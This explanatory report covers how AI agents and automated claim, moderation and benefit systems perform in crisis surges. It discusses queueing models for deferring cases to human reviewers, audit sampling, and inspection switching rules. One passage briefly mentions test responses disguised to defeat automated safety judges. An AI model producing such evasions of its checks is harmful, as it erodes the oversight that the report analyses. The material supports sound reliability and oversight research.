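# The reliability of AI agents in crisis surges, when human review is scarcest

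## What a crisis surge does to automated decisions

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to roughly 30 per cent of San Francisco, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, and Waymo's driverless taxis stalled at darkened traffic lights. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that the cars' software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requests a remote check before moving, and that a spike in requests created a backlog and delayed some answers. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be Waymo's limited capacity to help so many cars at once, not the cars' software.

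Many other organisations use automated systems to make or prepare decisions, and a disaster can multiply the number needed. Insurers sort damage claims, governments pay benefits and emergency loans, and hospitals rank alerts about patients. In ordinary weeks people check some of these decisions, often the hard ones. A crisis surge is a sudden rise in cases, caused by an event that also changes what the cases look like. A hurricane, a pandemic or a regional power failure can produce one. The rush before Christmas usually isn't one, because the extra cases resemble the earlier ones. In a crisis surge an organisation has to decide how far to trust the system and which decisions to give to the few people who can still check them.

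### Three changes from one event

A crisis surge also changes the kinds of cases that arrive, which is harder for managers to see than a rise in volume on a chart. Machine-learning researchers call this distribution shift, meaning that the mix or nature of incoming cases differs from that of the cases on which developers built or tested the system. After a flood, for example, a claims system that has mostly handled burst pipes may receive claims for whole streets of flooded homes, from policyholders who have lost the usual paperwork.

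During a surge, fewer reviewers are free per case. Review capacity is the number of cases that the available people can properly examine in a given time. Utilisation is the rate at which cases reach them divided by that capacity. When utilisation is above 1, the backlog grows for as long as the surge lasts. Capacity may also fall, for example if the storm that floods houses also closes the claims office.

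Unfamiliar cases send still more work to people, because many systems defer some cases, passing them to a person instead of deciding them. Suppose a system defers 5 per cent of 1,000 daily cases, which gives reviewers 50. If a surge brings 4,000 cases a day and the system defers 15 per cent of them because its confidence is lower, reviewers get 600, which is twelve times their usual work from four times the caseload.

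Research on deferring cases to human experts has mostly assumed calmer conditions. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) point out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that most earlier work treats the expert's reliability as fixed and so leaves out fatigue. The analysis in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assumes a fixed distribution of cases and does not cover limits on experts' availability. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) does model a queue for scarce experts, but its cases come from one unchanging distribution and its experts are always right. A crisis can break all of these assumptions at once. In the queue model, the organisation learns whether an answer was correct only when a person reviews it. This suggests that when a crisis leaves few reviewers, the organisation learns least about the system's errors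 just when those errors are changing.

An error can be a wrongful approval, which grants a payment or action the organisation should have refused, or a wrongful denial, which refuses, freezes or cuts one it should have granted. A valid claim frozen in a reviewer's queue is a wrongful denial for as long as it stays there, so sending every case to human reviewers can also cause harm.

Errors tend to arrive together in a crisis because the same event causes the high volume, the unusual cases and the staff shortage. If a system wrongly denies an average of 2 per cent of 10,000 claims a day and each error is independent, the daily count will nearly always fall between 160 and 240, and a manager can staff an appeals desk to match. But if the errors share one cause, such as software that takes a house with no electricity use for an empty one, there may be hardly any on most days and several thousand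 after a regional blackout. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith describes a physical version of this problem in San Francisco, where some stalled taxis blocked others, and notes that such a jam is hard to clear if the operator handles each vehicle as independent.

Shared software also spreads a fault across organisations. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reports that when several firms rely on the same model, a person wrongly rejected by one firm gains much less from trying another than they would if the firms' errors were independent.

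The same difficulty arises when an organisation short of reviewers has a second AI system check the first. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often AI agents got the same forecasting questions wrong. Errors had a correlation of about 0.68 between agents built on the same model, so ten agents had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. The correlation was still about 0.40 between agents built on different models.

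A second check catches fewer errors when the two checkers tend to miss the same ones. If each checker misses a share p of bad decisions, and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss the same bad decision with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). When p is 10 per cent, independent checkers both miss 1 per cent of bad decisions. With a correlation of 0.40 they both miss nearly 5 per cent, and with 0.68 about 7 per cent. These correlations come from forecasting questions, which are very different from flood claims, so the correlations in a real surge could be higher or lower.

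### Levels of autonomy and the timing of review

One response to a surge is to change the system's level of autonomy, meaning how much it may do before a person must approve. Engineers have drawn up such scales for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for controlling undersea equipment at a distance to the levels now familiar from self-driving cars. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user. Applied to a storm-damage claim, they might look like this:

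| Level | Person's role | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A claims handler does the work and calls on the agent for advice or a summary. |
| 2 | Collaborator | Handler and agent divide the tasks, and the handler can take over any of them. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent runs the assessment and asks the handler for judgement along the way. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent stops only when it is stuck or needs sign-off, for instance on a large payment. |
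| 5 | Observer | The agent assesses and pays. The handler can read the log or switch the agent off. |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability. Developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a less capable one run alone on a narrow task. An insurer could therefore change the level of autonomy at the start of a storm without changing the model.

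Whether to lower or raise the level is much less clear. Lowering it sends more cases to people who are already behind, while raising it removes a check just as the cases become unfamiliar. Staying at level 4 is also a problem, because requests for approval grow with the caseload, and Feng and colleagues note the risk that disengaged users will rubber-stamp them.

The organisation also has to choose whether people review decisions before or after they take effect. If review comes first, the payment or the car waits until a person approves it. Mistakes are easy to correct at that point, but everyone in the queue waits longer, including the people whose cases were fine. If review comes later, when staff are free, a bad decision has already begun to cause harm, and a single fault can repeat thousands of times before anyone reviews a case.

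Two arrangements are meant to limit that harm. A provisional decision takes effect at once but is small and open to later correction, like an advance on an insurance claim. A look-back review re-examines the system's decisions after the surge. Both depend on being able to undo mistakes. An insurer can easily top up an underpayment but will struggle to recover money from a fraudster who has vanished, and paying a benefit two months late does not give a family back the flat it lost. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises a similar doubt about rollback as a safeguard for agents, since some of their actions may be irreversible.

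### Why accuracy on ordinary days misleads

A vendor may truthfully report that a system decides 95 per cent of cases correctly. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that such a claim needs a stated operating envelope, meaning the range of users, inputs and conditions it covers. They also argue that the evidence for the claim holds only while those conditions stay materially the same. A surge can take the system outside that range. It can also cut overall accuracy sharply by raising the share of harder cases, even if the system gets no worse at any type of case.

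A hypothetical insurer uses a system that decides 98 per cent of routine claims and 70 per cent of unusual claims correctly. A storm does not change either rate.

| | Ordinary day | Surge day |
|---|---|---|
| Routine claims | 900 | 2,000 |
| Unusual claims | 100 | 3,000 |
| Wrong decisions on routine claims | 18 | 40 |
| Wrong decisions on unusual claims | 30 | 900 |
| Overall accuracy | 95.2% | 81.2% |

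Claims have risen fivefold and wrong decisions nearly twentyfold, from 48 to 940. Suppose the insurer's reviewers can examine 60 claims a day. If they knew which claims had been decided wrongly, they could catch every error on an ordinary day, but on the surge day they would still have to leave 880 unreviewed.

Kim, Jo and Chae give the general rule for two groups in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026). The change in the overall error rate equals the change in the harder group's share multiplied by the gap between the two groups' error rates. In this example, the change is (0.60 − 0.10) × (0.30 − 0.02) = 0.14, which raises the error rate from 4.8 to 18.8 per cent. A surge of easier cases has the opposite effect, so a hailstorm that produced thousands of near-identical dented cars might raise overall accuracy.

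The unwelcome direction is probably more common, because systems tend to be weakest on the types of case that were rare in their training data, and a disaster can suddenly make those types common. Kim and colleagues ran a simulation with a model for data in tables, the form most claims records take. Two majority groups supplied 90 per cent of the training data, but all four groups were equally common in the test. Accuracy averaged about 66 per cent across the groups and was only about 31 per cent in the worst one.

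An insurer could have calculated the drop in the example as soon as it saw the new mix of claims, but only if it had kept accuracy figures for each type of claim rather than just the average. Even then, it could not have predicted errors on a type of claim missing from its records. In a real disaster, accuracy on familiar types may also fall.

### Rules, scores and AI agents

Much of the record on surges concerns rule-based software, which is simpler than today's agents. It applies conditions that people wrote, such as refusing an application when the name does not match a tax record. Staff can read the rule, and the same input gives the same result. Once they find one mistake, they can search for every other case that met the same condition.

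Statistical scoring uses patterns in past cases to produce a number, such as a probability of fraud, and the organisation chooses the threshold at which it refuses or investigates a case. The reasons behind a score can be hard to recover, and its meaning depends on the population. A sudden change of address and bank account may be a fair sign of fraud in normal times, but after a flood it may only show that someone was displaced.

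An AI agent carries out a task over several steps, using tools or acting on records, rather than only giving an answer. It might read a claimant's letter, look up the policy, ask for a photograph, work out an amount and pay it. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no standard definition of the term. They quote both OpenAI's phrase "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" and an Anthropic definition that stresses a language model's control over its own process and tools.

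Unlike a fixed rule, an agent built on a language model can succeed at a task on one run and fail at it on the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates consistency from average accuracy by running each task many times. If an agent succeeds on a share p of the runs, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's consistency is the average over all tasks. An agent that always solves the same 80 per cent of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while one that solves every task 80 per cent of the time scores 0.36. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first fails on the same tasks each time, so staff could learn to recognise those tasks and route them to a person.

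Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Stronger models have come out since, so the result is better evidence that capability can improve without a similar gain in reliability than it is of how reliable agents are now.

Errors can also build up within a single case. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment by Barrak on a chain of agents that planned, carried out and critiqued a task. A flawed plan at the first step was the largest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors passed to them.

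*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) observes that a person overseeing a score has one output to check, while an agent takes a long series of intermediate actions faster than anyone can review them.

Findings about older automation apply to AI agents where they depend on arithmetic or human behavior. A queue grows the same way whether a rule or an agent fills it, and the case-mix calculation holds for any system whose error rates differ by type of case. Human habits probably carry over too. Mitchell and colleagues return to what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation, that operators lose more of the skill and awareness they need to step in as a system does more. They see early signs of the same effect with AI agents. If they are right, staff called in to help during a crisis may be out of practice at the work they have to take over.

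Error rates for rules and scoring models do not carry over to agents, which could make more errors or fewer. An agent that reads a note explaining that the deeds were lost in the flood may request another document, where a rule-based system would refuse the claim. But an agent may also take several wrong actions on one file where a scoring model would have produced one wrong number. Review times do not carry over either. A reviewer who needs five minutes to check a fraud score may need much longer to follow an agent's searches, messages and payments, so staffing figures from a claims office that used scores could be far too low for one that uses agents.

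## Queueing models: when to send a case to a person

The longer reviewers spend on each case, the sooner their team falls behind. Queueing theory models this with two rates. The arrival rate λ is the number of cases that reach the reviewers in a day, and the service rate μ is the number that one reviewer can finish in a day. A team of m reviewers can finish mμ cases a day, so its utilisation is λ/(mμ). The same quantities describe the remote staff whose backlog delayed Waymo's taxis. An AI agent that asks for approval several times during one task raises λ, and slower checks lower μ.

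### Waiting times below full capacity

A team with spare capacity still has queues, because cases arrive in bunches and some take longer than others. For cases that arrive at random and wait their turn, the standard result is Erlang C, a formula that takes its name from a Danish engineer who studied telephone exchanges. Let a = λ/μ, which is the number of reviewers the work keeps busy on average. The probability that a new case has to wait is

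P = X / (X + Y), where X = (aᵐ/m!) × m/(m − a) and Y = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵐ⁻¹/(m − 1)!

and the average wait is P/(mμ − λ). The denominator is the team's spare capacity, so the wait grows without limit as utilisation approaches 1.

Suppose an insurer has 20 reviewers who each finish 60 claims in an eight-hour day, or one every eight minutes. Together they can handle 1,200 a day.

| Claims reaching reviewers each day | Utilisation | Chance of having to wait | Average wait |
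|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 34% | 0.8 minutes |
| 1,080 | 0.90 | 55% | 2.2 minutes |
| 1,140 | 0.95 | 76% | 6 minutes |
| 1,188 | 0.99 | 95% | 38 minutes |

The work rises by 19 per cent between the first row and the last, while the average wait rises almost fiftyfold. These figures are long-run averages for a steady flow of cases, so they describe a busy season better than a disaster.

A 38-minute wait hardly matters for a roof repair, but it could be far too long when an agent is about to send money abroad. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed design for controlling AI agents as they run, ties the time allowed for a human response to the action's reversibility window, the period in which someone can still undo it. On that view, the insurer should compare its waiting times with the longest acceptable wait for each kind of action.

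### Ten days of storm claims

Once utilisation passes 1, there is no stable average wait to calculate. The backlog grows each day by arrivals minus capacity.

On an ordinary day the insurer receives 10,000 claims and its system defers 10 per cent of them, which sends 1,000 claims to reviewers who can handle 1,200 a day. Then a storm brings 60,000 claims a day. Many look unfamiliar to the system, so it defers 25 per cent, and 15,000 claims a day reach the reviewers. The backlog grows by 15,000 − 1,200 = 13,800 claims a day. After ten days it is 138,000.

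When the number of claims returns to normal, 1,000 deferred claims still arrive every day, which leaves reviewers capacity for only 200 from the backlog. Clearing the backlog takes 138,000/200 = 690 days. If reviewers take claims in order, a policyholder who joins the queue at the end of the storm waits 115 days for a decision.

The storm did this much damage because volume and deferral share multiply:

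| | Claims a day | Share deferred | Reach reviewers | Backlog after ten days | Days to clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary load | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | None | None |
| More claims only | 60,000 | 10% | 6,000 | 48,000 | 240 |
| More deferrals only | 10,000 | 25% | 2,500 | 13,000 | 65 |
| Both | 60,000 | 25% | 15,000 | 138,000 | 690 |

An insurer that planned for each change separately and added the results would expect 305 days of recovery, less than half the true figure.

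If the insurer doubled its team for the ten days of the storm, 126,000 claims would still be waiting at the end, and the doubled team would need another 90 days to clear them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which proposes a review system with a fixed cap on reviewers' hours, concludes more generally that a backlog stays bounded only if something regulates what enters the queue.

### The price of one more deferral

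A fixed confidence threshold usually determines which cases go to a person. The insurer might, for instance, defer every claim on which the system is less than 90 per cent confident. This threshold doesn't limit how many claims are deferred, so in the storm the reviewers receive fifteen times as many. A fixed threshold can also fail unnoticed. If the system is highly confident in wrong decisions about a new kind of claim, it defers very few of them, and the queue looks normal while the errors go out.

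A congestion-aware rule also accounts for the queue. It sends a case to a reviewer only when the expected harm the reviewer would prevent outweighs the burden of the review plus the delay to everyone else in the queue.

That delay can be large. Each additional claim takes up 1/1,200 of the team's day and pushes back every later claim by that much until the queue next empties. On an ordinary day, this adds about ten minutes of waiting in total. But a queue that starts to build on the first morning of the storm will not empty for 700 days, during which the reviewers will finish 840,000 claims. One more deferral that morning therefore adds 840,000/1,200 = 700 days of waiting, spread thinly over all those policyholders.

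Leaving aside the reviewer's wages, if a day's wait costs a policyholder $5, an additional deferral costs other policyholders about ten cents on an ordinary day and $3,500 at the start of the storm. A claim with a 20 per cent chance of a wrong decision would be worth deferring at that point only if the error would cost more than $17,500.

As the insurer defers fewer claims, the queue shortens and the penalty for deferring a claim falls. The penalty settles roughly where reviewers receive as many claims as they can finish, which here means the 2 per cent of storm claims where a review prevents the most harm. The system then decides another 13,800 doubtful claims a day by itself. A congestion-aware rule can choose those claims sensibly, but it can't make the system's decisions on them more accurate.

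Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, prove that in a general model of this kind the best threshold for sending a case to a person rises with the length of the queue. Their model also lets the automated system switch between reliable and unreliable periods, as it might in a crisis. In an unreliable period, automated decisions become riskier, which favours sending more cases to people, but reviewers' time also becomes scarcer because many more cases will need it, which favours sending fewer. Wang and Rachev show that the system should send more cases in such periods if the added risk outweighs the scarcity of reviewers' time, which an insurer with 138,000 claims waiting could not assume.

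In a simulation of content moderation, ten posts a minute arrived for five reviewers. With a fixed threshold, the total penalty for errors, labour and delay was 58.4. A rule that took account of the queue reduced it to 27.0, and one that also took account of the system's reliability reduced it to 26.1. The rate of severe errors was 41 per cent with the fixed threshold, 4.7 per cent with the first rule and 2.5 per cent with the second. The comparison with the fixed threshold probably overstates the advantage of the new rules, because a different fixed threshold would have performed better. The one used produced an average queue of just 0.22 posts, which implies that it sent reviewers fewer than 3 per cent of posts and left them idle most of the time.

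Wang and Rachev also identify a capacity boundary. If an organisation's safety standard requires people to review more cases than they can finish on average, no threshold can both meet the standard and keep the queue from growing for ever. The boundary is based on long-run averages, so an organisation can be within it and still fail badly in a surge. If the insurer had one ten-day storm in every 1,000 days, an average of 1,140 claims a day would need review. That is within its capacity of 1,200, but every storm would leave 138,000 claims waiting.

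If managers leave the threshold alone, reviewers may ration their attention themselves. *Queue & AI* (2026) models teams that check AI-written drafts, where every minute spent on one draft delays the others. As congestion grows, reviewers check only the more suspicious drafts and let more through unread. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that an explicit cap at least lets people audit and challenge this choice, and that without one, overload lowers the quality of review unnoticed.

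### Sending posts to moderators

In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) turn the congestion-aware rule into an algorithm that a platform could run without forecasting arrivals or staffing. In each period of their model, a new post may arrive. The system sees the post's type, such as its format or wording, but not whether the post is harmful. It decides whether to leave the post up for now, whether to send it for review, and which waiting post the reviewers should take next. A review reveals whether the post is harmful and corrects any mistake. The number of reviewers can change between periods.

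For each type of post, let r be the expected loss per period from the system's best guess, and ℓ the number of periods during which people will view the post. Without a review, the expected loss is r × ℓ. A review after d periods reduces it to r × d, so a late review saves little.

The algorithm, BACID, sends a post for review when

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

where Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The constant β is 1/√(Kℓₘₐₓ), for K types and a longest lifetime of ℓₘₐₓ. With four types that each last 400 periods, β is 1/40. Posts with r = 1 then go to review as long as no more than 10 of them are waiting, and posts with r = 0.2 as long as no more than 2 are. Reviewers next take a post from the type with the highest product of queue length and service rate.

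This keeps the queue for each type at or below βrℓ + 1, however many posts arrive. The insurer had no such limit on its backlog.

Lykouris and Weng measure BACID's performance by its regret, which is how much its average loss exceeds that of an idealised policy with the same reviewers. They first show why two simple policies fail. Suppose one post arrives every period and the reviewer finishes one every two periods on average. Sending nothing for review wastes a person who could have checked half the posts, while sending everything makes the queue grow until each review comes too late to matter. Under either policy, regret grows in proportion to the posts' lifetime. BACID's regret grows at most with the square root of the lifetime, so the upper bound on its regret at most doubles when posts last four times as long. Lykouris and Weng also prove that no deterministic policy can improve on square-root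 growth in every setting.

In a simulation of 500,000 periods, the platform alternated between nine reviewers for 4,000 periods and two for 1,000. BACID's regret stayed close to zero. Five other policies did much worse, including one that used the arrival rates and staffing levels but not the current queue. This suggests that knowing the queue length helps even when managers have excellent forecasts. However, the simulation used two invented types of post rather than data from a working platform.

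So far, r has been known for each type. In practice the system has to estimate it from the reviewers' decisions, which it gets only for the posts it sends them. Lykouris and Weng call this selective sampling. A common remedy is optimism, which treats each type as if a review were worth as much as the data so far allow. Lykouris and Weng construct a case where optimism fails. Text posts arrive first, stay up for a long time and are harmful half the time. Video posts arrive later, stay up for less time and are harmful 95 per cent of the time. The text queue is always longer, so the reviewers almost certainly never reach a video, and the system, with no labels for videos, leaves them all up.

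Their solution is a second queue, with priority, for types of post whose correct default decision is still uncertain. It holds one post at a time, so it takes up little capacity. In a simulation of 100,000 periods, the optimistic version reviewed no posts of the later type, while the version with the priority queue soon identified them as harmful.

As with the videos, if a new kind of storm claim first appears when thousands of familiar claims are already waiting, an insurer that works through its longest queue first may learn nothing about it for weeks.

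### Learning which answers to trust

Saketos and colleagues study the same problem for large language models. Their system receives one query at a time, along with the model's answer and a confidence score, and either gives the answer or defers the query to an expert. They penalize the system for wrong answers, expert reviews and time spent in the queue.

The best policy again depends on the queue. In their experiments the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting query. The expert has a 35 per cent chance of finishing a query each round. Even with nobody waiting, a deferral carries an expected penalty of at least 0.25 + 0.03 × 0.65/0.35, or about 0.31, so the system should never defer an answer with more than a 69 per cent chance of being right. This threshold falls as the queue lengthens. The queue is full when eight queries are waiting, and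 the system then can't defer at all.

The rule requires an estimate of how often answers at each confidence level are right. A simple average of past reviews is risky. If the first few reviews at some level make the model look more accurate than it is, the system stops deferring answers at that level and gets no more labels that could correct the mistake. KL-PBD, the algorithm that Saketos and colleagues propose, avoids this by using a cautiously low estimate of accuracy, which rises towards the true figure as reviews accumulate.

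The caution is considerable. Suppose 90 per cent of reviewed answers at some confidence level have been right. Over a run of 100,000 queries, the formula gives these lower estimates:

| Completed reviews | Share right | Lower estimate of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 15% |
| 100 | 90% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 84% |

With an empty queue, the system could need about 100 reviews before it reliably accepted answers that are right nine times in ten. The experiments used 21 confidence levels, and each needs its own reviews. That workload is manageable over 100,000 queries but heavy in the first days of a crisis.

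Saketos and colleagues prove that the total extra loss from learning grows only logarithmically with the number of queries when accuracy at every level is clearly above or below the bar. In the worst case, it grows with the square root of the product of the number of levels and the number of queries. They also prove that no algorithm could do much better in either case. The average extra loss per query therefore shrinks over a long run, but it may still be high when a ten-day surge ends.

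The experiments used two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions, with small open-weight models from the Qwen family. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the confidence score was the share of answers that agreed. On the mathematics problems the score was informative, and a policy that took it at face value did about as well as KL-PBD. On the medical questions the score was barely informative. When all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right 79 per cent of the time and the smaller one 68 per cent. On these questions, the policy that took the score at face value had 20 to 65 times as much regret as a less cautious variant of KL-PBD, which had the lowest regret in every test.

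The experiments also varied the expert's speed. Policies that ignored the queue did as well as those that tracked it when the expert cleared every query before the next one arrived, but generally did far worse when the expert was slower. Larger models may have better confidence scores than the ones tested, so the gaps may differ in size for them. The experiments also covered only single answers. An agent that takes twenty steps would need a confidence score for the whole sequence or a deferral decision at each step.

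### When a crisis breaks the assumptions

These models handle changes in volume better than changes in the cases themselves. Lykouris and Weng let arrivals and staffing rise and fall without warning. The method of Saketos and colleagues does not need the mix of confidence scores or the experts' speed in advance, but it requires both to stay constant.

A policy can also score well in these models and still allow a great deal of harm, because regret compares it with the best that the same reviewers could have done. In an extreme example from Lykouris and Weng, all the posts arrive while no reviewers are on duty and expire before the reviewers return, so even the best policy corrects no mistakes. An insurer whose office has flooded could likewise follow an excellent deferral rule and still make thousands of bad decisions.

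The more serious problem is that both learning algorithms assume a type of case, or a confidence level, carries the same risk throughout. Suppose reviewers have checked 1,000 claims at some confidence level and found 90 per cent of the decisions right, which gives a lower estimate of 84 per cent for the system's accuracy. A storm then reduces the true accuracy at that level to 50 per cent. With the costs that Saketos and colleagues used, the system never defers a case whose estimated accuracy is above 69 per cent, so it keeps deciding all these claims itself. It therefore receives no new labels for them, and its estimate stays at 84 per cent. Using the lower estimate protects against having too little evidence, but not against outdated evidence. Lykouris and Weng leave open the case where harm changes over time.

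Wang and Rachev allow reliability to change, but they assume the controller always knows which state the system is in. They suggest statistical tests that compare new inputs with old ones. Such a test would probably detect a storm, since the claims look so different. Managers couldn't use it to learn how many decisions were wrong, because the inputs alone don't contain that information.

Delay makes the problem worse. On the first day of the storm, the insurer's system defers 15,000 claims. By the end of the tenth day, its reviewers have finished 12,000. If they work in order, even if the queue was empty at the start, everything the insurer has learned about storm claims comes from the first day. Claims from the next nine days may be quite different if, say, the water rose later or fraudsters took a few days to organise. Reviewing some of the newest claims first would give earlier warning,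 but people who have already waited longer would have to wait even more.

All three models also leave out reviewers' mistakes, which reduce the benefit of deferring a case and add wrong labels to the data used for later estimates. Wang and Rachev note that reviewer fatigue would add a trade-off, because deferring more cases would also make the reviews worse.

In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) model reviewers more realistically by estimating each person's errors from past decisions and assigning cases within each reviewer's own workload limit. They tested the method on one million synthetic bank account applications, of which 1.1 per cent were fraudulent. A system that approved every application would be 98.9 per cent accurate, so the method weighs the cost of each kind of error instead of counting errors.

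Individual limits can help in a surge because a manager can lower them for staff who are exhausted or new to the work, and send the hardest cases to the people who handle them best. But the limits don't determine what happens to the cases left over, and the estimates of each person's errors come from ordinary times. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, had already pointed out that learning to defer often requires a human prediction for every past case, which few organisations have. No organisation can have such a record for a new kind of claim.

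An insurer can get some of the missing labels by having people review a few randomly chosen claims that the system was confident about. Each of those reviews takes time that could go to a claim that looks more doubtful, so the insurer has good reason to keep the number small during a storm.

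## Sampling theory: how many decisions to check in a surge

An insurer can estimate how often its system is wrong during a storm by drawing a random audit sample, a set of decisions picked by chance that people fully re-examine. The number of checks needed depends on how precise the estimate must be and hardly at all on how many decisions the system has made.

For an error rate p and a margin of error e, 95 per cent confidence requires about

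n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

checks. If roughly 10 per cent of decisions are wrong and the insurer wants an estimate within 2 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.09/0.0004, or about 865. The total number of decisions, N, matters only through a correction that divides n by 1 + (n − 1)/N:

| Decisions made | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 464 |
| 50,000 | 850 |
| 5 million | 865 |

If 10 per cent of claims are wrong, a claim picked at random has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, whether the pile holds 50,000 claims or 5 million. This is true even if one software fault caused all the errors, because the insurer picks the claims to check at random.

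The 20 reviewers in the earlier example can finish 1,200 claims a day. If a full re-examination takes no longer than an ordinary review, they could do 865 checks in less than three-quarters of a day, even though the ten-day storm brings 600,000 claims. Halving the margin to 1 point would take about 3,460 checks. An insurer that wants a separate figure within 2 points for each of ten types of claim could need about 8,650 checks, which is more than a week's work for the whole team.

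Reviewers may find no errors in a sample even when the error rate is above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n checks are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So after n checks without an error, the insurer can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean checks the limit is 1 per cent, which could still mean 600 wrong decisions on a day with 60,000 claims.

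### How soon a daily sample shows a rise

Suppose the insurer checks 200 randomly chosen decisions every day, which takes a sixth of its reviewers' time. At an error rate of 5 per cent, they find 10 errors on an average day, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3. If a storm raises the rate to 15 per cent, the expected count rises to 30.

Managers who investigate whenever the count reaches 20 would have a false alarm roughly once a year. They would notice the jump to 15 per cent on the first day about 98 per cent of the time. With the same rule, they would take about two weeks on average to notice a rise from 5 to 7 per cent, by which time a ten-day storm would be over.

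A sample of 200 decisions is better for detecting a problem than for measuring its size. If the error rate is 15 per cent, one day's estimate has a margin of about 5 percentage points either way.

### Random and targeted review

In targeted review, reviewers check cases that look risky, such as large payments or low-confidence decisions. This usually catches more errors per hour than random review, but it doesn't measure the overall error rate. Suppose the system decides 45,000 storm claims in a day and gets 3,500 of them wrong. Reviewers check the 900 that look riskiest and find 300 errors. If the insurer applied that one-third error rate to all 45,000 decisions, it would estimate 15,000 errors, more than four times the true number.

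Targeted review can also make an agent look more reliable than it is because, like a fixed deferral threshold, a review of low-confidence decisions misses confident errors. Trends are hard to read too, since reviewers may find more errors only because the risk score has improved. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes audits of how well people understand AI-assisted research, gives auditors wide discretion over what to examine but recommends choosing a portion at random, or by stratified sampling, so that they can track trends.

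Stratified sampling divides the decisions into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. The insurer can sample a risky group more heavily and correct for this with weights. The weight for each error is 1 divided by the claim's chance of selection, so an error found in a group sampled at 1 in 100 counts as 100 errors.

| | High-risk claims | All other claims |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 5,000 | 40,000 |
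| Chance of selection | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| Checks | 500 | 400 |
| Errors found | 150 | 20 |
| Estimated errors in the group | 1,500 | 2,000 |

The estimate is 3,500 errors in 45,000 decisions, or 7.8 per cent. Without the weights it would have been 19 per cent. A simple random sample of 900 would have found about 70 errors instead of 170. Its margin of error would have been only slightly smaller, at 1.75 points instead of 1.95.

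The weights are valid only if every decision has a known chance of selection above zero. Very small chances are also a problem, because one error found in a group sampled at 1 in 1,000 adds 1,000 to the estimate. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) found that AI agents told to pick requests for review at random picked them predictably or hardly ever, so an organisation should make the random draw in ordinary trusted code.

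*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses similar weights to control the share of a system's errors that escape review. People review every decision below a confidence threshold and spot-check the rest at random. An error found in a spot check raises the threshold sharply, because it represents many others, while each error found below the threshold lowers it a little. Over time, the share of errors that escape settles at a target the organisation chooses, such as 20 per cent.

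This guarantee needs no assumptions about the cases or the confidence scores, so it holds under distribution shift, but it doesn't limit the number of reviews. If a storm made the confidence scores useless, reviewers would have to check about 80 per cent of all claims to let only 20 per cent of errors through. That would be 48,000 claims a day for a team that can handle 1,200. The basic method also updates its threshold after every decision. Gibbs and colleagues offer a version for batches, but its guarantee weakens as batches grow. With one batch of 60,000 claims a day, the guarantee would be too loose to be useful by the end of a ten-day storm.

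In one test, GPT-5.4 screened 7,040 language model responses for unsafe content, and the share of unsafe responses that escaped human review stayed close to the target. On a second set of 1,361 responses, including some disguised to defeat automated judges, that share slightly exceeded the target with two of the three methods tested.

### Switching rules from factory inspection

Manufacturers have had written rules for decades on when to inspect more strictly and when to ease off. In acceptance sampling, an inspector checks a random sample from each lot, or batch of items, and accepts or rejects the whole lot according to the number of defects. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) sets the following conditions for changing the level of inspection:

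| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Inspectors reject two lots out of five or fewer in a row. |
| Tightened to normal | They accept five lots in a row. |
| Tightened to a complete stop | They reject five lots while inspection is tightened. |
| Normal to reduced | They accept at least ten lots in a row with few defects, and production is steady. |
| Reduced to normal | They reject a lot, or production becomes irregular or delayed. |

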